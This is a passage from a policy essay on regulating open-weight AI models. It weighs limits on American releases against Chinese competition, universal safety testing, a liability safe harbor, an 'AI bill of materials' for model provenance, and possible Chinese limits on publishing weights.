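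Another Just Security article warns that shutting down American open-weight development would send the rest of the world to Chinese models. This is a strong objection to restricting only American models, but a weaker one to a safety test that applies to everyone. Hedlin wants the government to make safer American open models a national priority, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights, which would protect those who meet set conditions from liability. Better American models would win over businesses, but criminals would still have access to Chinese ones.

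Several policies fall between a ban and doing nothing. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, rejects both extremes, and MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would require the same safety testing of every model. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the House committees' proposals, which include an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models inside a product. Once a company has downloaded, modified and renamed a model, its customers may not know where it came from. Hubs can't solve this problem, but a bill of materials would help.

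A decision by the Chinese government may have the greatest effect on open-weight release. Sharma and the House committees both mention reports that China is considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models. If Chinese labs stopped publishing the weights of their best new models, Hugging Face would have no copies of those models to remove. The models they have already released would remain available, and skilled users could keep modifying them.
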